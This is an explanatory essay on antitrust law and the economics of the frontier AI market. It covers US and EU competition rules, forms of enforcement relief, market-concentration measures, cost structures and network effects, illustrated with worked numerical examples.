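# Why a leading AI firm might seek relaxed antitrust enforcement, and what winner-take-most markets mean for competition policy

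## What does antitrust law forbid, and how can it be relaxed?

Antitrust law, which most countries outside the United States call competition law, forbids agreements, conduct and mergers that harm competition. Its familiar targets are cartels, monopolists that shut out rivals, and mergers between large competitors.

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their market may turn out to be winner-take-most, meaning that one or a few firms tend to get most of the sales. Antitrust enforcement threatens the large profits of a firm that leads such a market. The same firm may also want to agree with its rivals on safety measures, which antitrust law can make risky. In 2026 AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump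 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A profit motive and a safety motive can lead to the same request, so judging it requires knowing what the law forbids and how much each kind of relief would permit.

### Agreements, monopolies and mergers

The main US federal antitrust laws are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act and Federal Trade Commission Act, both passed in 1914. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce them. Congress wrote all three in general terms and left the courts to decide, case by case, which practices are illegal, according to the FTC's overview of the statutes.

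Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", so it takes at least two parties to break it. The owners of a small town's two petrol stations break it if they agree on a price, but not if one merely reads the other's sign and matches it, because they have not agreed to anything. Taken literally, the ban would cover almost any business partnership, so the Supreme Court long ago confined it to unreasonable restraints.

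Courts have two main ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, they treat some agreements as illegal without proof of their effects and hear no justification for them. This rule covers price fixing, bid rigging and market division in horizontal agreements, which are agreements between competitors at the same level of a market. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what American universities could offer their athletes, the Supreme Court described this as a fact-specific assessment of market power and market structure to determine the restraint's actual effect on competition.

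Which rule a court applies often decides the case. Under the rule of reason, two drug companies that share a laboratory can argue that neither could have developed the medicine alone, but no justification will help them if they fix its price. It is unclear whether courts can consider other kinds of benefits, such as safety, even under the rule of reason. One of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that Supreme Court precedent may forbid judges to weigh such benefits against a loss of competition.

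Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids monopolization, which a single firm can commit on its own. In an old case, a newspaper in Lorain, Ohio, was lawfully the town's only daily, but it broke the law by refusing advertisements from local businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the Supreme Court said that holding a monopoly and charging monopoly prices is lawful, and that the prospect of doing so encourages firms to take the risks that produce innovation. A plaintiff must show that the firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power wilfully, as opposed to growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". According to the FTC, courts also look closely at whether the firm had a legitimate business reason for what it did.

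An AI company that won 90 per cent of its market by building the best model would not have broken US antitrust law, but it would risk doing so if it then paid cloud companies to refuse to serve its rivals.

*Trinko* shows how narrow section 2 can be. Verizon owned New York's local telephone network, and a 1996 telecommunications law required it to share that network with competitors. Regulators investigated after competitors complained that many of their orders were going unfilled, and Verizon ended up paying $3 million to the US Treasury and owing its competitors $10 million. A customer of one of those competitors then sued under section 2 and lost, because antitrust law itself imposes almost no duty to help a rival. Some lower courts had made an exception for "essential facilities", assets that competitors cannot do without or reasonably duplicate. The Congressional Research Service's *The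 Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* notes that *Trinko* put the future of that doctrine in doubt. A leading AI developer would therefore usually be within its rights to refuse to share its model or computing power with a rival.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government can go to court over a planned merger of a city's only two hospitals before prices rise. Since 1976, companies have had to notify the government of large deals in advance.

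A company convicted under the Sherman Act faces a fine of up to $100 million, or more if the conspirators' gains or the victims' losses were very large. An individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The Justice Department usually brings criminal charges only for clear and intentional offences such as price fixing. Private parties can also sue for three times their losses under the Clayton Act. Most states have their own antitrust laws, which state attorneys general and private plaintiffs enforce.

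European law has similar rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Two washing machine makers who agreed to delay a more efficient model until next year would fit that description. Article 101(3) exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only the restrictions needed to achieve those aims, and leave the parties unable to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

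Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position. A dominant printer maker might violate it by selling ink only to shops that also buy its paper. Dominance alone is lawful in Europe too, but the treaty's list of abuses begins with unfair prices (European Union, 2016). A dominant firm can therefore break European law by charging too much, which section 2 of the Sherman Act allows.

### Market power and how to measure it

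Much of this law depends on market power, the ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. The Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*, a 2008 report that the department withdrew as policy a year later, defines monopoly power as substantial market power that is "durable rather than fleeting". Durability could matter a good deal in AI, where a firm may have the best model for a few months and then lose its lead.

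Before a court can judge a firm's power, it usually has to define the market by product and geography, as the open textbook publisher Lumen Learning explains. The standard method is to suppose that one firm controls every product in the proposed market and raises the price slightly, typically by 5 per cent. If so many customers would switch to other products that the increase would lose money, the proposed market is too narrow and should include those products. Free chatbots have no price to raise, so the test has to use a fall in quality instead.

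Whether a company looks like a monopolist can depend on how the market is defined. Suppose a company makes 60 per cent of all sales of AI coding assistants and 15 per cent of all sales of AI software to businesses. It looks like a possible monopolist in the narrower market and an ordinary competitor in the wider one, so lawyers on each side will argue for the definition that helps their case.

Once the market has boundaries, economists measure its concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the recipe: square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the sum is

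40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Four firms of equal size would score 2,500, so the extra 500 points come from differences in firm size. A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000. US agencies consider a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800, so even a market split equally among five firms, which scores 2,000, is highly concentrated.

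The index does most of its work in merger cases. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the Merger Guidelines that the department and the FTC issued jointly in 2023, the agencies presume a merger illegal in either of two situations:

- the index after the merger exceeds 1,800 and the merger raises it by more than 100 points;
- the merged firm's share exceeds 30 per cent and the merger raises the index by more than 100 points.

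A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, to 3,400, and the agencies would presume the deal illegal. The companies could rebut the presumption, but the further the figures were above the thresholds, the stronger their evidence would have to be. If a firm with 40 per cent bought a start-up with 1 per cent, the index would rise by only 80. A leader can therefore buy a very young rival without triggering the presumption, and the agencies would need other evidence to challenge the deal.

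The thresholds are agency policy, but the presumption behind them comes from a 1963 Supreme Court decision. The agencies loosened the thresholds in 2010 and restored the older, stricter figures in 2023. In February 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, confirmed that the 2023 guidelines would stay in effect. Some doubt that such figures suit AI. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, a comment to the two agencies from a former FTC general counsel, warned that a snapshot of market shares is a poor guide where technology changes fast. This is a fair caution about what the index can predict, but not a reason to stop measuring concentration.

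### The AI supply chain

AI is a chain of markets, each with its own degree of concentration. Chips are at the bottom. Nvidia designs the leading processors for training and running AI models, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites descriptions of TSMC's position as a "near monopoly" and ASML's as a "near-total monopoly", and mentions reports of a Justice Department investigation into Nvidia.

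The next layer is cloud computing, in which companies fill data centres with these chips and rent out the capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet are the largest providers. The developers of frontier models form the layer above, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead in late 2026. The top layer is applications, the products that people and businesses use, such as chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. The leading model developers sell their own applications, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They compete with Microsoft's Copilot and with many smaller software companies, some of which rent their models from the developers they compete with.

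Ownership and contracts link the levels of the AI industry. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which also buys computing power from them. An FTC staff report (2025) examines such partnerships. Because of these links, a lenient policy towards mergers or agreements at one level can change who has bargaining power at another.

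### From an exemption to a decision not to sue

Relief from antitrust law comes in several strengths. The table runs from strongest to weakest.

| Form of relief | Who can grant it | Effect on private lawsuits | Effect on state lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Stops federal claims about the exempt conduct | Stops federal claims; stops state-law claims only if Congress overrides state law |
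| Statutory safe harbour | Congress | Suits continue, usually on easier terms for the defendant | Suits continue; the statute can ease their terms too |
| Agency guidance or business review letter | Justice Department; FTC for its own guidance and advisory opinions | None | None |
| Lenient merger review or settlement | Justice Department or FTC; a judge must approve the department's court settlements | None | None |
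| Decision not to sue | Justice Department or FTC, each for itself | None | None |

Congress can exempt specified conduct from antitrust law by statute. Felstead's model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes without violating the antitrust laws. Courts can also infer an exemption when Congress has set up a detailed regulatory scheme that antitrust suits would disrupt. Congress can rule out such an inference in advance, as it did in the telecommunications law at issue in *Trinko*. Creating an AI regulator could therefore give the companies it oversees some antitrust immunity unless lawmakers prevented it.

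A safe harbour is narrower, setting conditions under which conduct will not face a challenge or will face lighter penalties. The main statutory example is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research ventures and bodies that set technical standards. Courts must judge these under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for a plaintiff's actual losses rather than triple that amount. Felstead points out that the act excludes agreements to restrict output.

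Agencies can also create safe harbours, but only by stating how they themselves will act. The Justice Department and the FTC included such "safety zones" in their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The FTC announced in February 2026 that the two agencies were seeking public comment on new guidance. Abbott proposed safe harbours for AI research ventures, shared infrastructure, safety testing and standards, and certain exchanges of information, but would exclude plain agreements on price, output, wages or customers.

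Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the arrangement. The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. Either can reassure a cautious legal department, but the agency can change its mind later, and no court or state has to follow it. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 still preferred this route to an exemption, partly because an agency can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can update a statute that technology has made outdated. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a September 2026 article by Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise argues that existing routes leave AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a "waiver" suggests.

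Agencies can also relax enforcement less visibly through merger review. They can shorten the review, accept a promise to sell part of the business, or let a deal through unchanged. In 2026 the Justice Department introduced a faster review option. Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*, written by Paul Weiss lawyers, interprets it as a business-friendly turn. Because a completed merger is hard to undo, this relief is more durable in practice than its legal status implies. States can still act, however. In the first half of 2026, federal enforcers settled a number of merger cases while state attorneys general pursued deals independently, including Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*. The states later settled the Paramount case, as Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*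 reported.

The weakest form of relief is a decision not to sue. It needs no statute and often no announcement, but a later administration can reverse it. A Supreme Court ruling has left the FTC as answerable to the president as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, so the White House now has more say over such decisions. But private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for damages, long enough to outlast a friendly administration. Only Congress can give a company lasting protection from federal lawsuits by customers and rivals. That protection would not extend to EU law, so American developers whose agreement restricted competition within the European Union would still have to satisfy Article 101(3).

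## Does the cost of building frontier models favour a few firms?

An AI developer spends heavily on research and training before it has a model to sell, then pays a much smaller sum each time a customer uses it. The upfront cost is the same whether the model attracts a thousand customers or a hundred million. The developer with the most customers can therefore spread that cost across more of them, and might undercut its rivals without breaking any antitrust law. The size of this advantage depends on how large the upfront cost is and whether rivals have to pay it in full.

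### Natural monopoly

Economists write a firm's average cost as

AC = F/q + m

where F is the fixed cost, q is the number of units the firm sells, and m is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Developers usually charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, so a convenient unit is a million tokens.

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run, and customers will buy 5 billion units of a million tokens each over its life. A single firm's average cost per unit is $3, made up of $1 for training and $2 for running the model. If two firms each train a model and split the sales equally, the average cost rises to $4 because each firm spreads its training cost over half as many units. The industry spends $20 billion instead of $15 billion to supply the same number of tokens, and the extra $5 billion is the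 cost of training a second model. A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could.

If sales grow to 50 billion units, one firm's average cost falls to $2.10, and two equal firms' to $2.20. The market is still technically a natural monopoly, since the second model still costs an extra $5 billion. But having two firms now raises average cost by only about 5 per cent, down from a third, and a second firm could make up that difference by running its model slightly more efficiently. Customers might also pay less with two firms, because a monopolist has no reason to keep its price as low as its average cost.

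Firms decide whether to enter by looking at their own profits, not at the industry's total costs. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, a supplier trains a model if its margin on each unit, multiplied by expected usage, covers the training cost. If N equal firms share total sales of Q at a price p, the same condition becomes

N ≤ (p − m)Q/F.

At a price of $4, a market of 5 billion units can support two firms and a market of 50 billion can support twenty. But twenty firms would probably not keep charging $4. If customers see the models as interchangeable, each firm can win sales by undercutting the others until the price is close to $2, which is too low for any of them to recover its $5 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and it is one reason a price war can leave very few firms in the market.

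### Why a bigger market may not bring in more firms

In the example, the training cost stayed at $5 billion while the market grew tenfold. *Sunk costs and market structure* (Sutton, 1991) explains why fixed costs often rise as a market grows. It distinguishes two kinds of sunk costs, which are costs a firm cannot recover by leaving the market. Exogenous sunk costs are set by technology, like the cost of building the smallest efficient cement works. Endogenous sunk costs are those where firms choose how much to spend. A firm can spend more on research or advertising to make its product more appealing, and the added appeal is worth more in a bigger market. Firms therefore spend more as the market grows, and a firm that doesn't match its rivals' spending loses its customers.

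If competition raises the training cost in the example from $5 billion to $50 billion while sales rise from 5 billion units to 50 billion, average cost returns to $3 with one firm in the market and $4 with two. At a price of $4, the market again has room for only two firms, although it is ten times as large.

*Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) calls the theory a "bounds approach" because it sets a minimum level of concentration, which a market can easily exceed. The minimum is high only if extra spending buys quality that customers will pay for and the same research improves the product for most of them. Where customers want very different things, a specialist can survive by serving one group well. General-purpose AI models seem to meet the second condition, since better reasoning helps programmers, accountants and biologists alike. It is less clear that most customers will keep paying for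 the best model once a cheaper one does the job.

If the cost of building a frontier model is fixed and stable, market growth would weaken a leading AI firm's position without action by competition authorities. If the cost is endogenous, meaning that firms choose to spend more as the market grows, a few firms could continue to dominate the market without breaking the law, since outspending rivals on research is legal.

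### What developers actually spend

Public discussion of cost usually concerns a single training run. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that a run cost about $100 million and that models then in development would cost about $1 billion. He expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts this forecast and cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models had been growing 2.4 times a year. At that rate a $100 million run would have cost under $600 million two years later, so Amodei was predicting that costs would grow much faster than they had been.

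The final run that produces a released model is only a small part of a developer's research computing costs, though. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about 10 per cent going to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. The final-run share was about 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. Total spending can also rise without larger final runs. For example, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the paper, OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The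 F in the formula is therefore closer to the cost of a whole research programme than to the cost of a final run.

The table compares that cost with revenue and the cost of serving customers, in millions of dollars. The OpenAI figures come from audited accounts, as reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* for 2024 and ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) for 2025. Epoch AI compiled the other rows, which count only computing costs, not researchers' pay, and so understate research costs relative to OpenAI's.

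| Developer and period | Revenue | Research and development | Serving customers | Research as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3,700 | 7,810 | 2,650 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13,070 | 19,180 | 7,500 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 0.9 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 2.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 6.8 |

OpenAI's research spending, a fixed cost, rose by $11.4 billion in a year when its revenue rose by $9.4 billion. This looks partly like Sutton's endogenous case, but revenue grew faster in proportion, to 3.5 times its earlier level, while research spending grew to 2.5 times. If that pattern continued, the market would outgrow research spending and leave more room for rivals. One year at one company is too little evidence to tell, and 2026 may look different. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to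 spending about $50 billion on computing that year, for research and customers together, roughly triple the 2025 amount.

The 2025 accounts also allow a rough estimate of the cost of duplicating research. OpenAI spent $26.7 billion on research and on serving its customers. If two companies had each run the same research programme and split those customers, together they would have spent $45.9 billion, 72 per cent more. That is an upper limit, because a second company could copy some of what the first had learned.

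Running a model is also expensive, which weakens the case for natural monopoly. Software companies can often serve one more customer for almost nothing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship, and spent about $4 billion on computing to answer customers' requests. The larger the marginal cost, m, is compared with the fixed cost per unit, F/q, the less a big firm gains from its size.

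Anthropic's revenue has risen quickly relative to its computing costs. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it was taking in more than two dollars, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an article on the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing. Spreading fixed costs over more sales would produce such an improvement, but so would higher prices or cheaper computing.

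All these figures describe developers at or near the frontier. Catching up with last year's frontier is much cheaper. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario study, projects that frontier training runs will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while the cost of reaching the previous frontier's "good enough" level will fall to about $5 million. In that scenario, the few companies that could afford frontier runs would sell a premium product to customers who needed it, and many others would compete for routine work. These projections could be far off.

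### The natural monopoly argument since 2023

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an early and influential working paper for the Brookings Institution, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, with one producer or a handful. They attributed this to the combination of high fixed costs and low running costs, economies of scope (one firm can make several products more cheaply than several firms can make one each), and a shortage of chips, data and skilled researchers. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where older chips and less specialised engineers are good enough.

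Vipra and Korinek argued that a newcomer has a high average cost because it spreads the fixed cost of building a model over few customers. It must therefore win a large share of the market quickly or lose money for years. Each generation of models raises that fixed cost. They doubted that newcomers could avoid the problem through imitation, citing research in which small models trained on the answers of larger ones could mimic them on general questions but lacked their breadth and depth.

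OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model when Korinek and Vipra wrote the earlier version of their paper. Fourteen months later, according to the revised version, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than 20 months. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs, and *Concentrating Intelligence* described the market as close to Bertrand competition, in which firms undercut one another on price.

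Korinek and Vipra still accepted that there are economies of scale, but argued that the number of firms depends on two growth rates. Rising investment requirements reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, while rising capabilities make the market bigger. In terms of the earlier condition, N rises if (p − m)Q grows faster than F and falls if it grows more slowly. They thought it unclear which would grow faster. They also pointed out that many digital platforms competed fiercely and lost heavily for years before a shake-out left one or a few of them with monopoly profits, so low prices today are weak evidence of how competitive the market will eventually be.

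By the measure in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), market concentration fell by more than half between 2023 and 2026 even as training costs rose, which counts against the prediction of a single winner. The weaker prediction of a handful of firms at the frontier has held up better. Epoch AI counted only five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025. The original paper allowed for either outcome, so its account of costs is consistent with this evidence, but those costs have not yet been high enough to keep out determined and well-funded rivals.

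### Chips, capital and economies of scope

A newcomer needs chips as well as money, and until recently almost everyone bought them from Nvidia. Korinek and Vipra cite a Wells Fargo estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main chips for AI. When supply is short, the chips tend to go to the firms that can pay most or reserved them earliest.

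Tully reports that Anthropic has reserved capacity through contracts worth $630 billion with suppliers that include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic must pay 70 per cent of that, about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the total depends on what one counts. Either total is more than five times the company's $122 billion in cash and short-term investments.

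Such contracts can discourage entry even when spare chips are available. A developer that has already committed to pay for capacity can serve another customer at very little extra cost, so it would rather cut its prices than leave machines idle. A newcomer that must still buy its own capacity has to expect a price war. The contracts are also risky for the developer. If demand disappoints, it still owes the money, and a competitor that waited may be able to rent the unused machines cheaply.

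Renting computing power has made entry easier in some ways. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, because other companies owned most of the data centres it used. SpaceX, which now develops models itself, rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. But renting leaves a developer dependent on suppliers who may also be competitors. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Google can avoid some of this dependence because it has its own chips and cloud.

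Capital alone is a weaker barrier than the sums suggest. Investors have funded several developers at once, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. xAI's rapid rise showed that an owner willing to spend enough could reach the frontier quickly. But money cannot quickly increase the number of people who know how to build frontier models. Korinek and Vipra note that such researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips and talented colleagues, so a new company short of both has to pay a premium to hire them away.

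Economies of scope add to the advantage of size, because the same model can write software, plan a holiday and answer questions about health. Suppose a general model costs $5 billion and adapting it to each profession costs another $100 million. One company could serve lawyers and doctors for $5.2 billion, while two companies that each trained their own model would spend $10.2 billion in total. But a company serving lawyers could instead rent a model from a developer or adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It may also have specialised data that the developer lacks. Economies of scope therefore favour a small number of general models more than a small number of AI products, as long as developers keep renting out their models on reasonable terms.

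### When AI speeds up its owner's research

The forces described so far also operate in industries such as aircraft manufacturing and semiconductors. Korinek and Vipra identify another that is specific to AI, which they call an intelligence feedback loop. A developer whose internal models are better than its competitors' can use them to write code and do other research, and so finish its next model sooner. In their account, the leader could keep pulling further ahead as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model that improved itself without human help could give its owner a large monopoly.

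Faster research can widen the capability gap between two developers without lengthening the leader's head start. Suppose two developers have equal resources, one is three months behind the other, and models improve by 10 points a month on some scale. The gap is 30 points. If AI assistance raises the pace to 40 points a month for each developer when it reaches the same stage, the follower will still be three months behind, but the gap will grow to 120 points. If progress instead slows to 2 points a month for both, the same three-month delay will leave a gap of only 6 points.

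Imitation changes the delay itself. A simple model puts the forces together. Let A be the leader's capability and B the follower's, and suppose that

dA/dt = cAᵠ and dB/dt = cBᵠ + s(A − B).

Research effort, c, is the same for both. The exponent φ is positive if the help from better models outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress, and negative if the difficulty wins. The follower closes a share s of the gap each month by imitation. If the gap is small, subtracting one equation from the other shows that it grows at a monthly rate of approximately

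φr − s

where r is the leader's own monthly rate of improvement. Say the leader improves by 10 per cent a month and φ is 0.5, so that feedback widens the gap by 5 per cent a month. If imitation closes 8 per cent of it, the gap shrinks by 3 per cent a month. If secrecy cuts imitation to 2 per cent, the gap grows by 3 per cent instead. These numbers are invented, but they show that the feedback can be real and the lead can still shrink.

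Nobody has good estimates of φ or s for frontier AI, but developers already include the feedback in their plans. Google said in 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, AI-driven AI research is the core of the company's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve it. A prospectus is a pitch to investors as well as a list of risks, so this is better evidence of Anthropic's plans than of how well the feedback works.

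A shortage of computing power may limit the feedback. Most research computing goes to experiments and other work before the final training run, so AI systems that generate ideas for experiments faster may simply lengthen the queue for chips. A leader with more chips than its rivals would be less constrained by this, and would also have a larger c. It would also matter whether the leader kept its best model to itself, because rivals can use any model it sells to speed up their own research, unless its terms forbid this.

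Imitation has so far been quick. Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. Followers can read published research, study how a rival's model behaves, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. They can also use distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million. If that figure covers only a training run, as published costs often do, the full cost of development was higher.

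Denain and Wu examined spending figures for signs that imitation lowers the cost of developing models. A company that can copy what works should need fewer experiments, so it should devote a larger share of its research computing to final training runs. MiniMax's share was about twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the result inconclusive because the data cover only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

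Imitation can keep a follower close to the leader but cannot by itself put it ahead, because there is less to copy as the gap narrows. It also reduces what the leader earns from being first. A developer that can charge a premium for only a few months must recover its research costs from those months' sales, which lowers Q in the condition for entry. Quick imitation could therefore lead to many firms just behind the frontier but fewer able to pay for advancing it.

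## When do network effects and switching costs lock customers in?

A rival that matches the leader's model within a few months still has to win over the leader's customers. Some will stay because they prefer the leader's product, which is ordinary competition. Others may stay because of a network effect, where the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Switching costs, which are the money, time or data a customer loses by moving to a rival, can also keep customers from leaving. Both can protect a leader whose model is no longer the best, and so turn a temporary lead into lasting market power.

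### How a market tips

Much of the economics of network effects goes back to *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), which examined products whose value to a user rises with the number of other users. Telephones have a direct network effect, because each new subscriber is one more person to call. The effect is indirect when it works through another group, as when a popular games console attracts developers, whose games attract more buyers.

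Suppose a product gives each user a value of

v + b × share

where v is the product's worth with no other users, share is the fraction of the market that uses it, and b is the strength of the network effect. Let v be 10 and b be 5 for two equally good products, one with 80 per cent of the market and the other with 20 per cent. The leader offers 10 + 5 × 0.8 = 14 and the rival offers 10 + 5 × 0.2 = 11. The rival needs 3 more units of quality, or an equivalent discount, just to draw level.

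If the rival's product is better by only 2 units, it offers 13, and nobody wants to be the first to leave the leader. Yet all customers would gain by moving together, since the rival would then offer 17 and the leader can never offer more than 15. In a market split 60 to 40, the same product would offer 14 against the leader's 13 and would start winning customers. Its success therefore depends on how far behind in market share it starts.

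Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that chance events early in such a contest can lock an economy into a technology that is not the most efficient. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile of Arthur, gives Facebook's contest with Myspace as an example of a market that an early lead can decide. Expectations also matter because, according to Klemperer (2004), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, a network that people expect to succeed will succeed for that reason. Showing that the wrong product won in any particular case is harder, and economists still dispute the most famous candidate, the QWERTY keyboard.

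Differences in taste can stop a market from tipping. Suppose a product's network benefit is 5 times its market share, and one of two equal firms gains a percentage point. Its product is then worth 5 × (0.51 − 0.49) = 0.1 units more than its rival's. If customers' preferences range evenly from 10 units in favour of one product to 10 units in favour of the other, that advantage sways only 0.5 per cent of them, so the gain fades and both firms survive. If preferences range over only 2.5 units either way, the same advantage sways 2 per cent, and each gain leads to a larger one until a single firm has the whole market. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that no single AI model dominated across business uses such as programming and marketing, suggesting that businesses' needs differ.

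Multi-homing, or using several competing products at once, also weakens the leader's advantage. Suppose half of the leader's customers in the 80–20 market also start using the rival's product. The rival then reaches 60 per cent of users and offers 10 + 5 × 0.6 = 13, so the gap shrinks from 3 to 1. Compatibility can close the gap completely. If users of either product can reach everyone on both, each product offers 15, whatever its share. Klemperer notes that large firms may prefer to stay incompatible for this reason.

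### When usage data improves the product

Users can also make a product better by generating data. Google Maps predicts traffic more accurately when more drivers use it, which attracts more drivers. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models this kind of competition, with a product's value given by s + f(N), where s is its value without customer data and f(N) is the improvement from N past customers.

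How data locks customers in depends on whose data improves whose product. With across-user learning, as in Google Maps, one customer's data improves the product for others. With within-user learning, a product adapts to one person, as a smart thermostat does by learning when its owner likes the heating on. Within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows over time, but it gives the firm no advantage in attracting people who have never used the product. A firm with both kinds can benefit from a true network effect. New customers know they will become attached to whatever they choose, so they want the product that other people's data will improve most.

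Starting with more data does not guarantee that a firm will win, even with across-user learning. Firms in the model will sell below cost to gain customers they can learn from, and a newcomer that can learn more from each customer can afford a larger subsidy. The size of the leader's advantage also depends on how much value each additional user's data adds. Suppose the data from 10 million users adds 4 units of value. If every user contributes equally, a rival with 1 million users has gained 0.4 units and is 3.6 units behind. If the first million users contribute 3 of the 4 units, the rival is 1 unit behind.

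In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright give further reasons why an advantage in data may not last. Old data may lose its relevance, and rivals may buy similar data elsewhere or copy the improvements without the data. Distillation makes copying a particular problem for AI developers. Data keeps its value longer where rare cases matter, as with self-driving cars, which are of little use until they can handle almost every situation they meet. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, may be more like self-driving cars than chatbots are, because a company might accept an occasional poor summary from a chatbot but not an agent that occasionally deletes a database.

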